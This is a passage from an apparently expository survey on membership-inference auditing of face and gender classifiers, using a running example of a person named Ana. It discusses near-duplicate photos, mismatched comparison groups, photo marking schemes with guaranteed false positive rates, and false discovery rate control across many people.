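This cut the number of queries by 84%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate was 3.3%, compared with 3.9% for all 50 versions and 1.2% for a test that used eight versions without grouping. The rates varied by about one percentage point between runs, so 3.3% and 3.9% are hard to tell apart. The detection rate also depends on the settings, and ranged from 1.9% to 3.4% across the nine combinations of group number and overlap that Saha and Nova tried. With 12 groups instead of eight and the same overlap, it was only 2.0%.

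This method differs from the blood tests because a mixed sample contains blood from every soldier in the group, whereas the audited model receives only one version from each group. The auditor assumes that the others would have scored similarly. That assumption is reasonable for 50 versions of one picture but riskier for 20 different photos of Ana, because the hat photo might be the only one with a trace, and a sharp portrait might be submitted in its place. With only 20 photos, her auditor can submit them all.

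### Near-copies of the same photo

Suppose a friend of Ana's brightened photo 9 and reposted it, and the company copied the friend's version for its training set. Ana's own file was never in the training set, but the classifier responds to it almost as if it had been. Normally, none of LiRA's reference models is trained on the brightened version, so the auditor would probably conclude that the company used Ana's file.

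Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, published in September, separate the possibilities by imagining four worlds. They call the near-copies of a file its family:

| | No near-copy in the training set | At least one near-copy in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact file not in the training set | Nothing used | Only the family used |
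| Exact file in the training set | Only the file used | Both used |

An ordinary test sets its threshold in the world where the company used nothing. This limits false positives in that world but not in the one where it used only the family. If the share of unused files with a near-copy in the training set is π, the real false positive rate is

(1 − π) · (rate with no near-copy) + π · (rate with a near-copy).

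If those rates are 5% and 59%, and one unused file in ten has a near-copy, the real rate is 10%.

The second rate can be very high. Liu and colleagues tested language models on CC-News, a collection that includes slightly different versions of the same article from many websites. They set the threshold to flag 1% of articles outside the training set, but it flagged 99.7% of those that had a near-copy in the training set. Removing the closest copies and retraining the model didn't solve the problem, because looser copies remained.

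For picture classifiers, they made families by altering CIFAR-10 pictures, for example by shifting them. This table gives the AUC for telling pairs of worlds apart:

| Comparison | Picture classifier | News language model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the file used, or nothing | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Only the family used, or nothing | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Both used, or only the family | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Only the bottom row matters for proving that a company used a particular file. For the picture classifier, the AUC in that row is barely better than guessing. Once near-copies have made the classifier confident about a picture, adding the picture itself changes almost nothing. A language model can still get better at predicting the exact words. To check that the difference was due to the task and not the kind of data, Liu and colleagues trained the same network on the same news items, once to sort them by topic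 and once to predict their text. The AUC in the bottom row was 0.53 for sorting and 1.00 for predicting text. A gender classifier also sorts, so Ana's auditor should expect an AUC of around 0.53.

The 59% in the example above comes from the pictures that were easiest to detect. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, the test flagged 59% of those pictures when the company in the experiment had trained only on their near-copies, and 61% when it had trained on both the pictures and the near-copies. Training the reference models on the near-copies too lowered both figures to 11%. This removed most of the false positives, but the test could no longer tell whether the exact file had been used. This method also requires the auditor to know the near-copies. In a test on text with eight near-copies per item, an auditor who knew only one still had a false positive rate of 70%, and needed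 to know four to lower it to 6%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can't rule out near-copies should report only that a developer used a particular file or something very similar. This would be a serious limitation for a photographer who licenses individual files. It matters much less to Ana, because she wants to know whether the company used any photo of her, and a brightened copy of photo 9 is a photo of her. The difference between using a particular image and using any image of a person seems to matter often in face datasets. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024) compared two widely used datasets and found that 5% of the images in the smaller one had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the larger one, while 47% of the people appeared in both.

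### When the test flags a neighbour

The false positives extend beyond near-copies. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an auditor shows a judge a list of files that a developer supposedly used. The developer finds other pictures that it certainly never used but that its model represents similarly, and asks the auditor to test those. If the test flags many of them too, the judge has little reason to trust the list.

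Rezaei and Liu tried this on several models. For CIFAR-10, they took the pictures for which an attack's predictions had the highest confidence and searched another public collection for their nearest neighbours with the same label. For one network, LiRA's false positive rate was 0.011% on ordinary pictures and about 100 times as high on the neighbours. For another, it was 0.034% and rose about 32-fold. Despite these large relative increases, LiRA still flagged only about 1% of the neighbours in both cases. A different attack's rate rose more than 1,800-fold from 0.003%. When they slightly altered pictures not used in training to bring them closer to a training picture in the model's representation, some rates rose by a factor of several thousand.

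Tests of membership inference usually include the actual training files, so they may make an attack look more precise than it would be for an auditor who holds only similar photos. This problem has been compared to one in firearms examination. In studies where the gun that fired a cartridge was always among the choices, examiners had a false positive rate of 0.02%. In a study where it could be missing, the rate was 1.5%.

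Flagging a neighbour of a training photo is an error at photo level but gives the right answer at person level. If the company used photo 9 and the test flags photo 10, which Ana took a minute later, the test is wrong about photo 10 but right that the company used one of Ana's photos. Rezaei and Liu suggest that existing attacks may therefore work better for people than for files, particularly in face recognition, where the photos nearest to one of Ana are likely to be of Ana. They didn't test this on faces.

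The benefit disappears if the neighbouring photo shows someone else, which is less likely with a face recognition model than with a gender classifier. For a gender classifier, the photo most like Ana in a hat may show another woman in a similar hat. If the company used that woman's photo and none of Ana's, a flag on Ana's photo would be wrong about both the photo and the person. Tao and Shokri's CelebA experiment also doesn't suggest that the benefit is large, because new photos of the celebrities in the training set were almost as hard to detect as photos of strangers.

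### Lookalikes and relatives

The hardest neighbours to exclude are people who look like Ana, and a large enough collection will contain some. Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. Among two million strangers, it would find two false matches for Ana on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 86%. Ana's sister would be more likely to be matched with her than any one of these strangers would.

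Dai and colleagues faced this problem when they checked how many of the 3,531 people in IJB-C were also in WebFace42M, a training set of about two million people. They compared faces directly, which an auditor can do only with access to the data. For each person, they found the most similar face in the training set. They also ran this search for 4,000 people from the training set, hiding each person's own entry, to learn how similar the best match would be for someone who wasn't in the set. They set the threshold for counting someone as present so that only 0.1% of those 4,000 searches would pass it.

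The method flagged 510 of the 3,531 people. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about four flags should have been mistakes. But reviewers confirmed only 69 of the 100 flagged people they checked, which suggests that over 150 of the 510 flags were doubtful. Some may have been true matches that the reviewers couldn't confirm. Unequal groups may also explain some of the doubtful flags. The researchers could use several photos of each person in IJB-C and keep the best match, but the hidden-entry searches used one photo per person and so had fewer chances of an accidental match.

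Training on a person also changes how a face recognition model handles that person's lookalikes, because the loss pushes the most similar strangers away. Dai and colleagues tested a model on another collection, first with everyone included and then without the people they had flagged as part of its training data. With the rate of false matches held at one in a million, the model failed to recognise two photos of the same person 13.9 times as often without those people, mainly because strangers' faces were easier to confuse and the threshold for a match had to rise. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. An auditor of a face recognition model might therefore learn something by comparing how well it and other models separate Ana from her sister.

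### Group photos and wrong names

If a photo shows Ana and her sister, the company may have trained only on a crop of the sister's face. In that case, a test that flags the whole photo as training data doesn't show that Ana's face was used. The auditor should crop each face separately and test only Ana's, although two crops from one picture still share lighting and background. Dias and colleagues count a photo as ambiguous if the second-largest face has more than 15% of the largest face's area. The auditor could use a similar rule to set aside the worst cases before testing.

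Wrong names are a separate problem. Researchers assembled many face datasets by searching the web for celebrities' names, and the results often included other people. Dai and colleagues list the noise rate of the original MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of ten million photos, as about 50%. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, distinguish label flips, where a photo of one person in the dataset carries another's name, from outliers, which show none of the people in the dataset. Dias and colleagues found that even the cleaned-up MS1MV3 had split identities, in which one person's photos appear under two or more names.

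Naming mistakes have little direct effect on a gender classifier, because it doesn't use names in training. For a face recognition model, they can hide the fact that a person's photos were used. If the company's dataset has Ana under two names, training pulls the photos under each name together but pushes the two groups apart. Her photos as a whole may then look no more tightly clustered than those of someone who isn't in the dataset.

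Wrong names can also contaminate the comparison group, whichever model the auditor is testing. Someone chosen as a non-member may be in the training set under another name, or because datasets overlap. Dai and colleagues flagged 89% of the people in MS1MV3 as present in WebFace42M, so an auditor who drew non-members from MS1MV3 to test a model trained on WebFace42M would get mostly members. Even a few members in the comparison group can make the test much less sensitive, which favours the developer. Suppose members score 3 standard deviations higher than non-members, so that a test with a false positive rate of 1% should detect 75% of them. If 5% of the comparison group are really members, and the auditor sets the threshold so that the test flags 1% of the whole group, it will detect only about 20% of members.

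A mistake in Ana's own collection can have the opposite effect. If one of her 20 photos actually shows her sister, and the company used it, the highest-score rule may lead to a false accusation that the company used Ana's images. The average is less sensitive to one wrong photo. To decide whether two folders showed the same person, Dias and colleagues required several photos in each folder to match photos in the other, and didn't let a single photo account for all the matches. Ana's auditor could similarly check doubtful photos against the rest of her collection. Checking them by eye is not enough, because human raters also make mistakes about whether two photos show the same person. The auditor should remove any photos that remain doubtful before calculating a single score.

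## How often the test accuses the wrong person

Suppose Ana's auditor has removed the doubtful photos and calculated one score for the rest. The score passes a threshold meant to give a false positive rate of 1%, but the company denies using her photos. The auditor has to explain where the 1% comes from.

A false positive rate is a claim about what would have happened if the company had *not* trained on Ana's photos. With D for the training set and U for the photos of Ana, as before,

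false positive rate = P(Ana's score passes the threshold in a model trained on D without U).

The probability that Ana gets a high score by chance covers everything that could vary when a company trains a model without her images, such as the random starting values of the model's parameters. The auditor has only one model and doesn't know whether her images were used to train it. To estimate the probability, the auditor would need many models that the company trained without her images.

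### The argument that these tests can't prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this problem is fatal for anyone who wants to convince a judge. They have in mind large commercial models such as chatbots and image generators. Their argument has four premises:

1. To be convincing, the accuser needs evidence that the test rarely accuses developers who didn't use the data.
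2. The rate that matters is how often the test would flag this particular data in models trained without it.
3. The accuser can't train such models, because the developer keeps its data and methods secret and retraining a large model costs too much.
4. Running the test on other data that the developer didn't use measures something else.

Some researchers conclude that nobody can show that the test's false positive rate is low, so a positive result can't prove that a person's images were used in training. They don't claim that the rate is high.

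A test on faces needs a low false positive rate as much as a test on text does. A higher rate is acceptable if Ana only wants a reason to ask the company for its records, because wrongly suspecting the company does less harm than wrongly concluding that it used her images.

An example adapted from Zhang and colleagues illustrates the premise that the false positive rate must be specific to Ana's data. Suppose half of the models the company might have trained without Ana's photos would still give her a very high score, perhaps because of which strangers' photos they were trained on last. None would do this for any of 99 other people. The auditor tests those 99 on the company's model, finds no false positives and reports a rate of about zero, even though the true rate for Ana is 50%.

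The rate averaged over all 100 people is 0.5%. That would be the right figure if the auditor had picked one of them at random to test. But Ana came forward herself, so the company could reasonably object that a low average proves little about her. Real differences between people are probably smaller than in this extreme example, but the auditor can't measure them with only one model.

The premise about retraining is weaker for faces than for chatbots. A gender classifier can be a small network, and even face recognition models take little enough computation that Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 of them. LiRA uses reference models to try to measure how models trained without a photo respond to it, which Zhang and colleagues consider impossible. The remaining obstacle is that the company's training data is secret. The auditor has to train on a guess at that data, and a poor guess makes the estimated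 false positive rate unreliable.

About 3% of the reference models trained without photo 9 would reach its score of 2.9. If the company's own collection contained more women in hats, models trained on that collection without photo 9 might average 2.0 instead of 1.0, and about 18% of them would reach 2.9. The auditor could train several sets of reference models on different plausible collections and report the highest false positive rate, but the company's real collection might be unlike any of them.

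So for a small face classifier, the auditor can estimate the false positive rate but can't guarantee it. Zhang and colleagues accept that membership inference is sound when researchers control the training, as in most of the experiments described so far. Those experiments show that a test had a low false positive rate on particular models and data, but that isn't evidence that the rate is low on the company's model.

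### How comparison groups fail

Most auditors would skip the retraining and set the threshold from a comparison group of people whose photos the company didn't train on. But Ana's photos may differ from theirs in ways that affect the score. Suppose her phone takes sharper pictures, and this alone raises each of her scores by 0.3 standard deviations. An auditor looking at the average score can't tell this apart from a training trace of the same size. A test meant to accuse an innocent company 1% of the time would then do so 16% of the time with 20 independent photos and 75% of the time with 100.

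*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of models that handle both pictures and text, describes differences like this as widespread but often too subtle to see. It checks for them by breaking pictures down into recurring visual elements and by measuring how much fine texture the pictures contain. Two portraits may look alike but differ in texture because one website compressed its files more than another.

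In Öztürk and Marcel's calculation, a change of pose shifted large models' results more than training did. Age may matter too. If the classifier is more confident about the gender of 30-year-olds than of teenagers, a comparison group of teenagers would make any 30-year-old look like part of the training set.

Many public face datasets consist of celebrity photos, often taken by professionals, so they are a poor match for Ana's holiday snaps. Celebrities are also the people most likely to be in the company's training set. Dai and colleagues could check one public dataset for such overlaps because they had downloaded WebFace42M in December 2024. Its official website has since disappeared, so an auditor starting now can't get a copy from there to repeat the check.

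Photos taken after the company released the classifier can't have been in its training data, but they are an unreliable comparison because they come from newer phones and show different fashions. Zhang and colleagues describe how the same problem misled researchers who tested language models. Articles published after a model's training mentioned later events, so they were easy to tell from older ones even without the model.

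One remedy is to compare items published just before and just after the date the developer stopped collecting data. Zhang and colleagues object that this works only for items from around that date, that the official date may be wrong, and that the developer may have collected some sources years earlier. If the company copied photos from Ana's social network in 2021 and released its classifier in 2024, photos she posted shortly before the release were never in the training set, so testing them would reveal nothing about the photos the company copied.

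Choosing photos posted after the release also doesn't guarantee that the people in them are non-members. If Ana posted a photo after the release, that photo is certainly a non-member, but Ana may still be a member through her older photos. If the audited model does face recognition, training on those older photos also changes how it represents her new ones. To use dates to identify people who are non-members, the auditor would need people who had no photos online before the release, and many of them would be small children.

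The auditor could instead compare the photos Ana posted with ones she took on the same occasions but never posted, so that the camera, lighting and face match. Maini and colleagues propose a similar comparison for text, between a published version and its unpublished drafts. One objection from Zhang and colleagues is that a final version differs from a draft. Ana's posted photos may likewise differ from the unposted ones, because she probably posted her best shots.

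Comparing published items with unpublished ones can also mislead because publishing something changes what else is on the web. A model that wasn't trained on the Harry Potter books would still give the name "Harry Potter" a higher score than a name the author rejected, since so many other pages mention it. This is less of a problem for Ana, because the most likely effect of posting a photo is that somebody reposts it, and a repost is still a photo of her. But the comparison has low power, as her unposted shots are so similar to the posted ones that training on a posted shot may raise the scores of both.

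### What a matched group would need

To audit the gender classifier for Ana alone, the comparison group would have to meet at least these conditions:

- *Known non-members.* The company didn't train on any photo of these people, under any name.
- *The same kind of collection.* Each person has about 20 photos, which resemble one another about as much as Ana's do.
- *The same route to the web.* The photos come from the same social network and the same years, with similar cameras and compression.
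- *Similar pictures.* The people match Ana in age, gender and demographic group, and their photos match hers in pose, lighting and things like hats and glasses.
- *Enough people.* If the test flags none of 300 independent people, the auditor can be 95% confident that the average false positive rate is below about 1%. For a rate of 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000.

These conditions are hard to meet together. The people most like Ana are other users of her social network whose photos were public in the same years. If the company copied that network in bulk, it probably copied their photos too. The users whose photos it certainly didn't copy may be those with private accounts, who may post different kinds of photos.

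The auditor can partly check how well the comparison photos match Ana's by training a program to tell them apart without querying the audited model. If the program succeeds, the differences it uses could also explain a difference in membership scores. The program should be given only features like sharpness, lighting and pose, because any good face recognition program can tell Ana from strangers. If it fails, that is reassuring but doesn't prove that the photos match. Even a perfectly matched group gives the average false accusation rate for people like Ana, and her own rate may differ.

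### When the auditor can't get similar photos

Sometimes the auditor can't obtain any suitable photos for training reference models. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of child sexual abuse material. An auditor may want to know whether a developer trained on it, but the law forbids the auditor to collect examples.

To simulate this, they used collections of harmless pictures and removed one class at a time from the auditor's data, but not from the audited model's training data. They then tested the auditor on pictures from the missing class. A reference model trained without a class gives that class's label a probability of about zero. Any normal confidence from the audited model then looks like a sign that it was trained on the picture, so the test produces many false positives.

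Thaker and colleagues got better results with quantile regression, which needs no reference models. The auditor submits many known non-members to the audited model and trains one network to predict, from the picture alone, the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. A picture counts as a member if its score exceeds this threshold. The network can learn, for example, to predict higher thresholds for sharp pictures, including kinds of picture it hasn't seen.

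On CIFAR-100, with images grouped into 20 broad classes, LiRA detected an average of 1.4% of the members in the missing class at a false positive rate of 1%. Quantile regression detected 3.8%, and RMIA often did worse than LiRA. These detection rates assume that the false positive rate is 1%, which the researchers could check because they had non-members from the missing class. A real auditor would have to set the threshold using other classes, so the actual false positive rate could be quite different.

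A gender classifier has only two labels, and the auditor can easily get photos for both, so the reference models won't fail completely. But a milder form of the same error is possible. Suppose Ana wants to check whether the classifier was trained on photos of her young daughter, but the auditor's reference models were trained only on adults. They will probably be less confident about a child than a classifier trained on thousands of other children. The auditor could then mistake the company's use of those children's photos for use of her daughter's.

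In *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (October 2026), Yang, Pradhan and colleagues try to correct the scores of a mismatched comparison group. Suppose strangers' blurry photos score 0 on average and their sharp ones score 0.4. Most of the photos are blurry, so the overall average is 0.1. If Ana's photos are all sharp and average 0.45, they look suspicious compared with the overall average of 0.1, but not compared with the 0.4 average for sharp photos.

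The method does this using the many features a pretrained network extracts from each picture. It learns how the features relate to the score among known non-members, then predicts how non-members with the same features as the training pictures would score. One version adjusts only the average score. Another adjusts the whole distribution, which is more useful when an audit depends on rare high scores.

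The prediction assumes that non-members with the same features score alike in both groups, and that the two groups' features overlap. If all the strangers' photos were blurry, Yang and colleagues would have to guess how sharp ones score. To estimate the error from such guesses, they set aside the non-members most like the training data, predict their scores from less similar ones and compare the predictions with the true scores. They repeat this with larger and smaller differences between the two sets, and lower their final estimate to allow for the likely error.

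In the paper's experiments on images and text, audits without a correction could greatly overestimate how much a model revealed about its training data, and the corrected estimates were much more stable. But the method needs some examples known to be in the training data, which Ana's auditor doesn't have. It also estimates the minimum the model reveals about its training data overall, not whether a particular person's images were used.

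### Marking photos before posting them

A better solution is for Ana to create her own comparison group before she posts anything. Zhang and colleagues show that this gives a false positive rate that she can calculate exactly, without knowing anything about the company's data. For a new photo, the test works like this:

1. Ana's software makes 100 versions of the photo, each with a different faint pattern added at random.
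2. It picks one version at random. Ana posts that one, keeps the other 99 secret, and gives a sealed record of all 100 and the choice to someone both sides would trust.
3. After the company releases its classifier, the auditor submits all 100 versions and calculates a membership score for each.
4. The auditor accuses the company only if the posted version has the highest score.

Suppose the company never used the photo, and its classifier happens to give version 37 the highest score. The classifier may have any number of odd reasons for preferring version 37, but none of them can depend on which version Ana's software picked. The chance that it picked 37 was 1 in 100, and the same is true whichever version comes first. The false positive rate is therefore 1%. More generally, if the auditor makes an accusation whenever the posted version is among the top k of n versions,

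false positive rate ≤ k/n.

Accepting any of the top five out of 100 versions would give a false accusation rate of 5%, and making 1,000 versions and accepting only the top one would give 0.1%. If the classifier rounds its probabilities, several versions may tie for first place, in which case the auditor should not make an accusation.

This avoids the problem with the 99 strangers because the randomness now comes from Ana's own draw, not from the company's training. Ana's camera, age and pose no longer matter either, since all 100 versions share them. She can use one pattern for all 20 photos and rank the 100 average scores, and the rate of false accusations is still 1%, however strongly the photos' scores are correlated.

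The guarantee holds only if the software picks the version at random and that choice doesn't affect the company's other training data. A repost breaks the second condition because it carries the same pattern. But if a repost caused the flag, the company would still have used a photo of her.

The guarantee also covers only wrong accusations. If the classifier hardly responds to the pattern, the posted version will come first only slightly more than 1% of the time, even when the company used it. Zhang and colleagues recommend one other kind of proof, which needs no marks and involves making a model reproduce the data. That can work for a chatbot, but a gender classifier can't output an image because it returns only two probabilities.

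### How well marked photos work

In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), a different team from the one that designed EMA, tested a version of this idea with two copies of each picture. Their software adds a faint pattern to make one copy and subtracts it to make the other, changing each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The owner flips a coin to choose which copy to publish. If the developer didn't use the pictures, the published copy should get the higher membership score about half the time, and the number of times it does follows the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of coin flips.

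With 20 photos, Ana would need at least 15 wins before accusing the company to keep the false positive rate below 5%, and at least 16 to keep it below 1%. Huang and colleagues use a stricter rule that lets the owner test the pictures in random order and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which saves queries when there are thousands of pictures. With only 20, their settings would require the published copy to win every time, so Ana would do better to test all her photos and count the wins.

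The table shows how many models the method detected out of 20 trained on marked pictures. The auditor saw only the models' labels and didn't know the correct ones. The limit on false positives was 5%.

| Share of the training set that the owner marked | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 2% | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 5% | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 10% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

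The method flagged none of 20 models trained without the marked pictures. Twenty models are too few to confirm a 5% limit on false accusations, but the limit follows from the coin flips and doesn't depend on this experiment. The method did worse with ten labels than with a hundred, which is a bad sign for Ana because a gender classifier has only two.

Her share of the training set would also be much smaller than 1%. If the company trained on a million photos, her 20 would be 0.002%. Chen and Pattabiraman (*Anonymity Unveiled*, 2025) tried Huang and colleagues' method on CIFAR-100 with only 0.1% of the data marked. The detection rate fell to 20% when the auditor could see the model's probabilities and to 5% when they saw only labels, which is no better than the permitted false-positive rate.

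The strict stopping rule may explain part of the fall. In CIFAR-100, 0.1% is at most 50 pictures. With 50 pictures, Huang and colleagues' settings require about 40 wins, whereas a simple count would require 32.

Chen and Pattabiraman's own method, MembershipTracker, dates from 2024 and uses much stronger marks. It blends each picture with random coloured stripes, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and adds a ripple-like noise pattern. The stripes give the model something unusual to memorise, and the noise makes the original content less useful for classifying the picture. The auditor then averages the loss over all of a person's pictures. Here is what each step added on CIFAR-100 at a false positive rate of 1%, when each person contributed 25 of the 25,000 training pictures:

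| Method | Members detected |
|---|---|
| Original pictures, tested one at a time | 1.3% |
| With stripes | 16.4% |
| With stripes and noise | 57.8% |
| With stripes and noise, averaged over each person's pictures | 100% |

Chen and Pattabiraman's full method detected every member with no false positives on five collections of pictures. One collection was CelebA photos of 307 people, though that model had learned to identify people rather than classify gender. The method also worked on a collection of 1.28 million pictures when each person had marked 63 of them. When each person had marked only 32, it detected over 75% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Reviewers for the conference that published the paper reproduced its results.

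On CIFAR-100, where models memorise a lot, much of the test's accuracy came from averaging across each person's pictures. With 15 *unmarked* pictures per person, a threshold low enough to detect every member flagged only 0.34% of non-members. Marks helped more when people had few pictures, cutting the false-positive rate from 7.2% to 0.6% with five each.

However, MembershipTracker's false positive rate is measured, not guaranteed. Chen and Pattabiraman set the threshold using 5,000 simulated people, made by adding other random marks to pictures that the model hadn't trained on. The rate might not hold for Ana, because her photos could differ from theirs. She could fix this by marking copies of her own photos with 99 other stripe patterns that she never publishes, and using those copies as the comparison group. That would combine MembershipTracker's strong marks with the 1-in-100 guarantee.

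An earlier marking method shows why the guarantee matters. Wenger and colleagues reported no false positives for it, but Chen and Pattabiraman noticed that their tests compared unused marks only with marks the model had trained on, so an unused mark would almost never be identified as used. When Chen and Pattabiraman compared unused marks with each other, the method wrongly identified one as used about 36% of the time.

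MembershipTracker's marks are visible on close inspection, which Ana might dislike on a portrait. The test is also weaker if the developer uses only some of a person's photos. When the developer used 15 of each person's 50 marked pictures, a threshold that caught every member also flagged 2.4% of non-members. When the test had only the model's predicted labels, it worked because stripes and noise made the model misclassify 78% of the marked pictures it hadn't trained on. A gender classifier would probably still get most marked faces right, so its accuracy would differ much less between pictures it had trained on and pictures it hadn't.

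Later studies extended the guarantee to smaller amounts of data. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2025) adapted their approach to single pictures in *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models* and tested it on image classifiers and other vision models. The owner of the picture can choose the false positive rate. *RepoMark* (2025) aims for a similar limit on wrong accusations for code owners with only 10 to 50 files, about as many as Ana has photos.

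In *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, Huang (2026) proves that the limit on false positives holds even if the owner keeps collecting evidence and stops whenever the evidence looks good. Huang also presents AcidWash, a way for a developer to clean marked data before training, which makes the data's use harder to detect while keeping the model useful. Cleaning doesn't make wrong accusations more likely, but it means that a negative result is weak evidence of innocence.

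Marking can't help with the 20 photos that Ana has already posted. The company may have copied them years ago, and she can't go back and choose at random which versions to publish. If she replaces them now with marked versions, she may detect a company that copies them later, but the test can't show whether anyone used the originals. She also can't mark the pictures of her that other people post, such as the one in her friend's wedding album.

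## Deciding about many people at once

Suppose a regulator takes up Ana's complaint and tests 10,000 users of her social network, with 20 photos of each. The company trained on all 20 photos of 100 of these users (the members) and on no photos of the other 9,900. A test that averages each person's 20 scores detects 16% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 16 members and 99 non-members. The accusation against the company is wrong for 99 of the 115 people flagged, or 86%.

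The false positive rate is a share of all the non-members, while the regulator needs to know what share of the list is wrong. If π is the share of members among the people tested,

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − π) · FPR / ((1 − π) · FPR + π · TPR),

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. The same test gives very different lists depending on π:

| Members among the people tested | Flags that are wrong |
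|---|---|
| 1% | 86% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% |

*The Certainty Bound* (2026), a paper on the reliability of scientific findings, gives the proportion of true cases below which most positive results are false as π = FPR / (TPR + FPR). For this test, it is 0.01/0.17, or 5.9%. A conventional scientific study, with a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, has the same limit, because both detection rates are 16 times the false positive rate and the limit depends only on that ratio.

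Experiments often hide this problem by testing equal numbers of members and non-members. In the OLMo 2 study, Banaei and colleagues calculated that, at a false positive rate of 1%, 79% of the flagged documents would be members if half of the tested documents were members, but only 0.8% would be if members made up 0.2% of those tested.

The regulator could raise the threshold, but with evidence this weak the members drop off the list almost as fast as the non-members:

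| False positive rate | Non-members flagged | Members flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 16 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |

### Limiting the share of wrong flags

The false discovery rate is the expected share of wrong flags on the list. If the test flags R people and V of them are non-members,

false discovery rate = average of V / max(R, 1),

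where the average is over many audits of the same kind. The "max" makes an empty list count as having no errors.

In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a way to keep this rate below a chosen limit q. It needs a p-value for each of the m people tested:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q/m, the second smallest with 2q/m, the third with 3q/m, and so on.
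3. Find the last person in the order whose p-value is at or below the cut-off, and flag that person and everyone before them.

Here is the procedure for six people with q set to 10%:

| Person | p-value | Cut-off | At or below the cut-off? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.004 | 0.017 | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | 0.030 | 0.033 | Yes | Yes |
| Ana | 0.055 | 0.050 | No | Yes |
| David | 0.062 | 0.067 | Yes | Yes |
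| Eva | 0.350 | 0.083 | No | No |
| Farid | 0.800 | 0.100 | No | No |

David is the last to pass, so the procedure flags him and the three people before him, including Ana, who missed her own cut-off. The reasoning is that if all six were non-members, you would expect about 6 × 0.062, or 0.37, of them to have a p-value of 0.062 or less by chance. With four people flagged, roughly 0.37/4, or 9%, of the flags should be wrong.

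Ana's result now depends on David's. If his p-value had been 0.070, the procedure would have flagged only Ben and Chloe, although nothing about Ana's photos would have changed.

For the regulator's 10,000 people, the first cut-off is 0.1/10,000, or 0.00001. Even with perfect p-values and independent results, the procedure would flag anyone in only about a quarter of such audits. In those audits, nearly 40% of the people flagged would be non-members on average. The false discovery rate is still below 10% because audits that flag nobody count as zero in the average. A rate below 10% therefore doesn't mean that each person on a list of two has a 90% chance of being a member.

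Banaei and colleagues got a similar result with real scores. They applied the procedure with a limit of 5%, and their main score identified no members, even when half of the candidates were members.

### Ranking people against known non-members

The procedure is only as good as its p-values, and p-values from a fitted bell curve are least reliable at the extremes, where the cut-offs lie. A conformal p-value avoids the curve by ranking a person's score among those of n people known to be non-members:

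p = (1 + number of non-members who score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 11 of 999 non-members score at least as high as Ana, her p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012. Both the 12 and the 1,000 include Ana herself, so the p-value can never be zero.

This works if the scores are exchangeable. If the company didn't use Ana's photos, her score must be equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000. She then has a 1% chance of being in the top ten, whatever the shape of the distribution. The scores don't have to be independent, but Ana can't differ systematically from the comparison group. For example, the condition would fail if her photos were taken with a sharper camera than theirs.

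In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use conformal p-values to judge whether a language model has memorised a text or can merely predict it well. They point out that the guarantee covers one text at a time and doesn't by itself limit the false discovery rate across many texts.

The size of the comparison group matters much more in a large audit. With 999 non-members, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. In the regulator's audit, the cut-off reaches 0.001 only at the hundredth person, so the procedure has to flag at least 100 people or nobody. Only 100 of the people tested are members, and most of them have unremarkable scores, so the procedure will usually flag nobody. To flag just one person, the regulator would need 99,999 known non-members.

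Using the same comparison group for everyone also makes the p-values dependent. If that group happens to have low scores, all the p-values will be too small. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure can tolerate this dependence. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) prove in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* that the limit still holds if the non-members being tested are exchangeable with the comparison group, even given the members' scores.

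### Results on pictures and text

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, applied these ideas to classifiers of everyday pictures. Their method converts the scores from an existing attack, such as LiRA, into conformal p-values, then adjusts them as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires. With LiRA on CIFAR-10 and the false discovery rate limited to 15%, 14.5% of the images flagged as training data had not been used in training.

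That is within the limit but higher than it should have been. Half of the pictures tested were non-members, and under Zhao and colleagues' theorem the rate should be at most the limit multiplied by that share, or 7.5%. The comparison scores may not have been fully exchangeable with the tested scores. In the version of the method that the paper describes in detail, the comparison scores come from the auditor's reference models, while the tested scores come from the audited model. The researchers report false discovery rates only for sets in which half or three quarters of the pictures were members. With three quarters, flagging every picture would give a false discovery rate of only 25%.

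Under the theorem, a nominal limit of 10% holds errors to 5% if half of the candidates are members, so the procedure is stricter than it needs to be. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) correct for this by estimating the share of non-members from the p-values close to 1, where members are rare, and multiplying every p-value by that share. They tested language models and models that handle both pictures and text.

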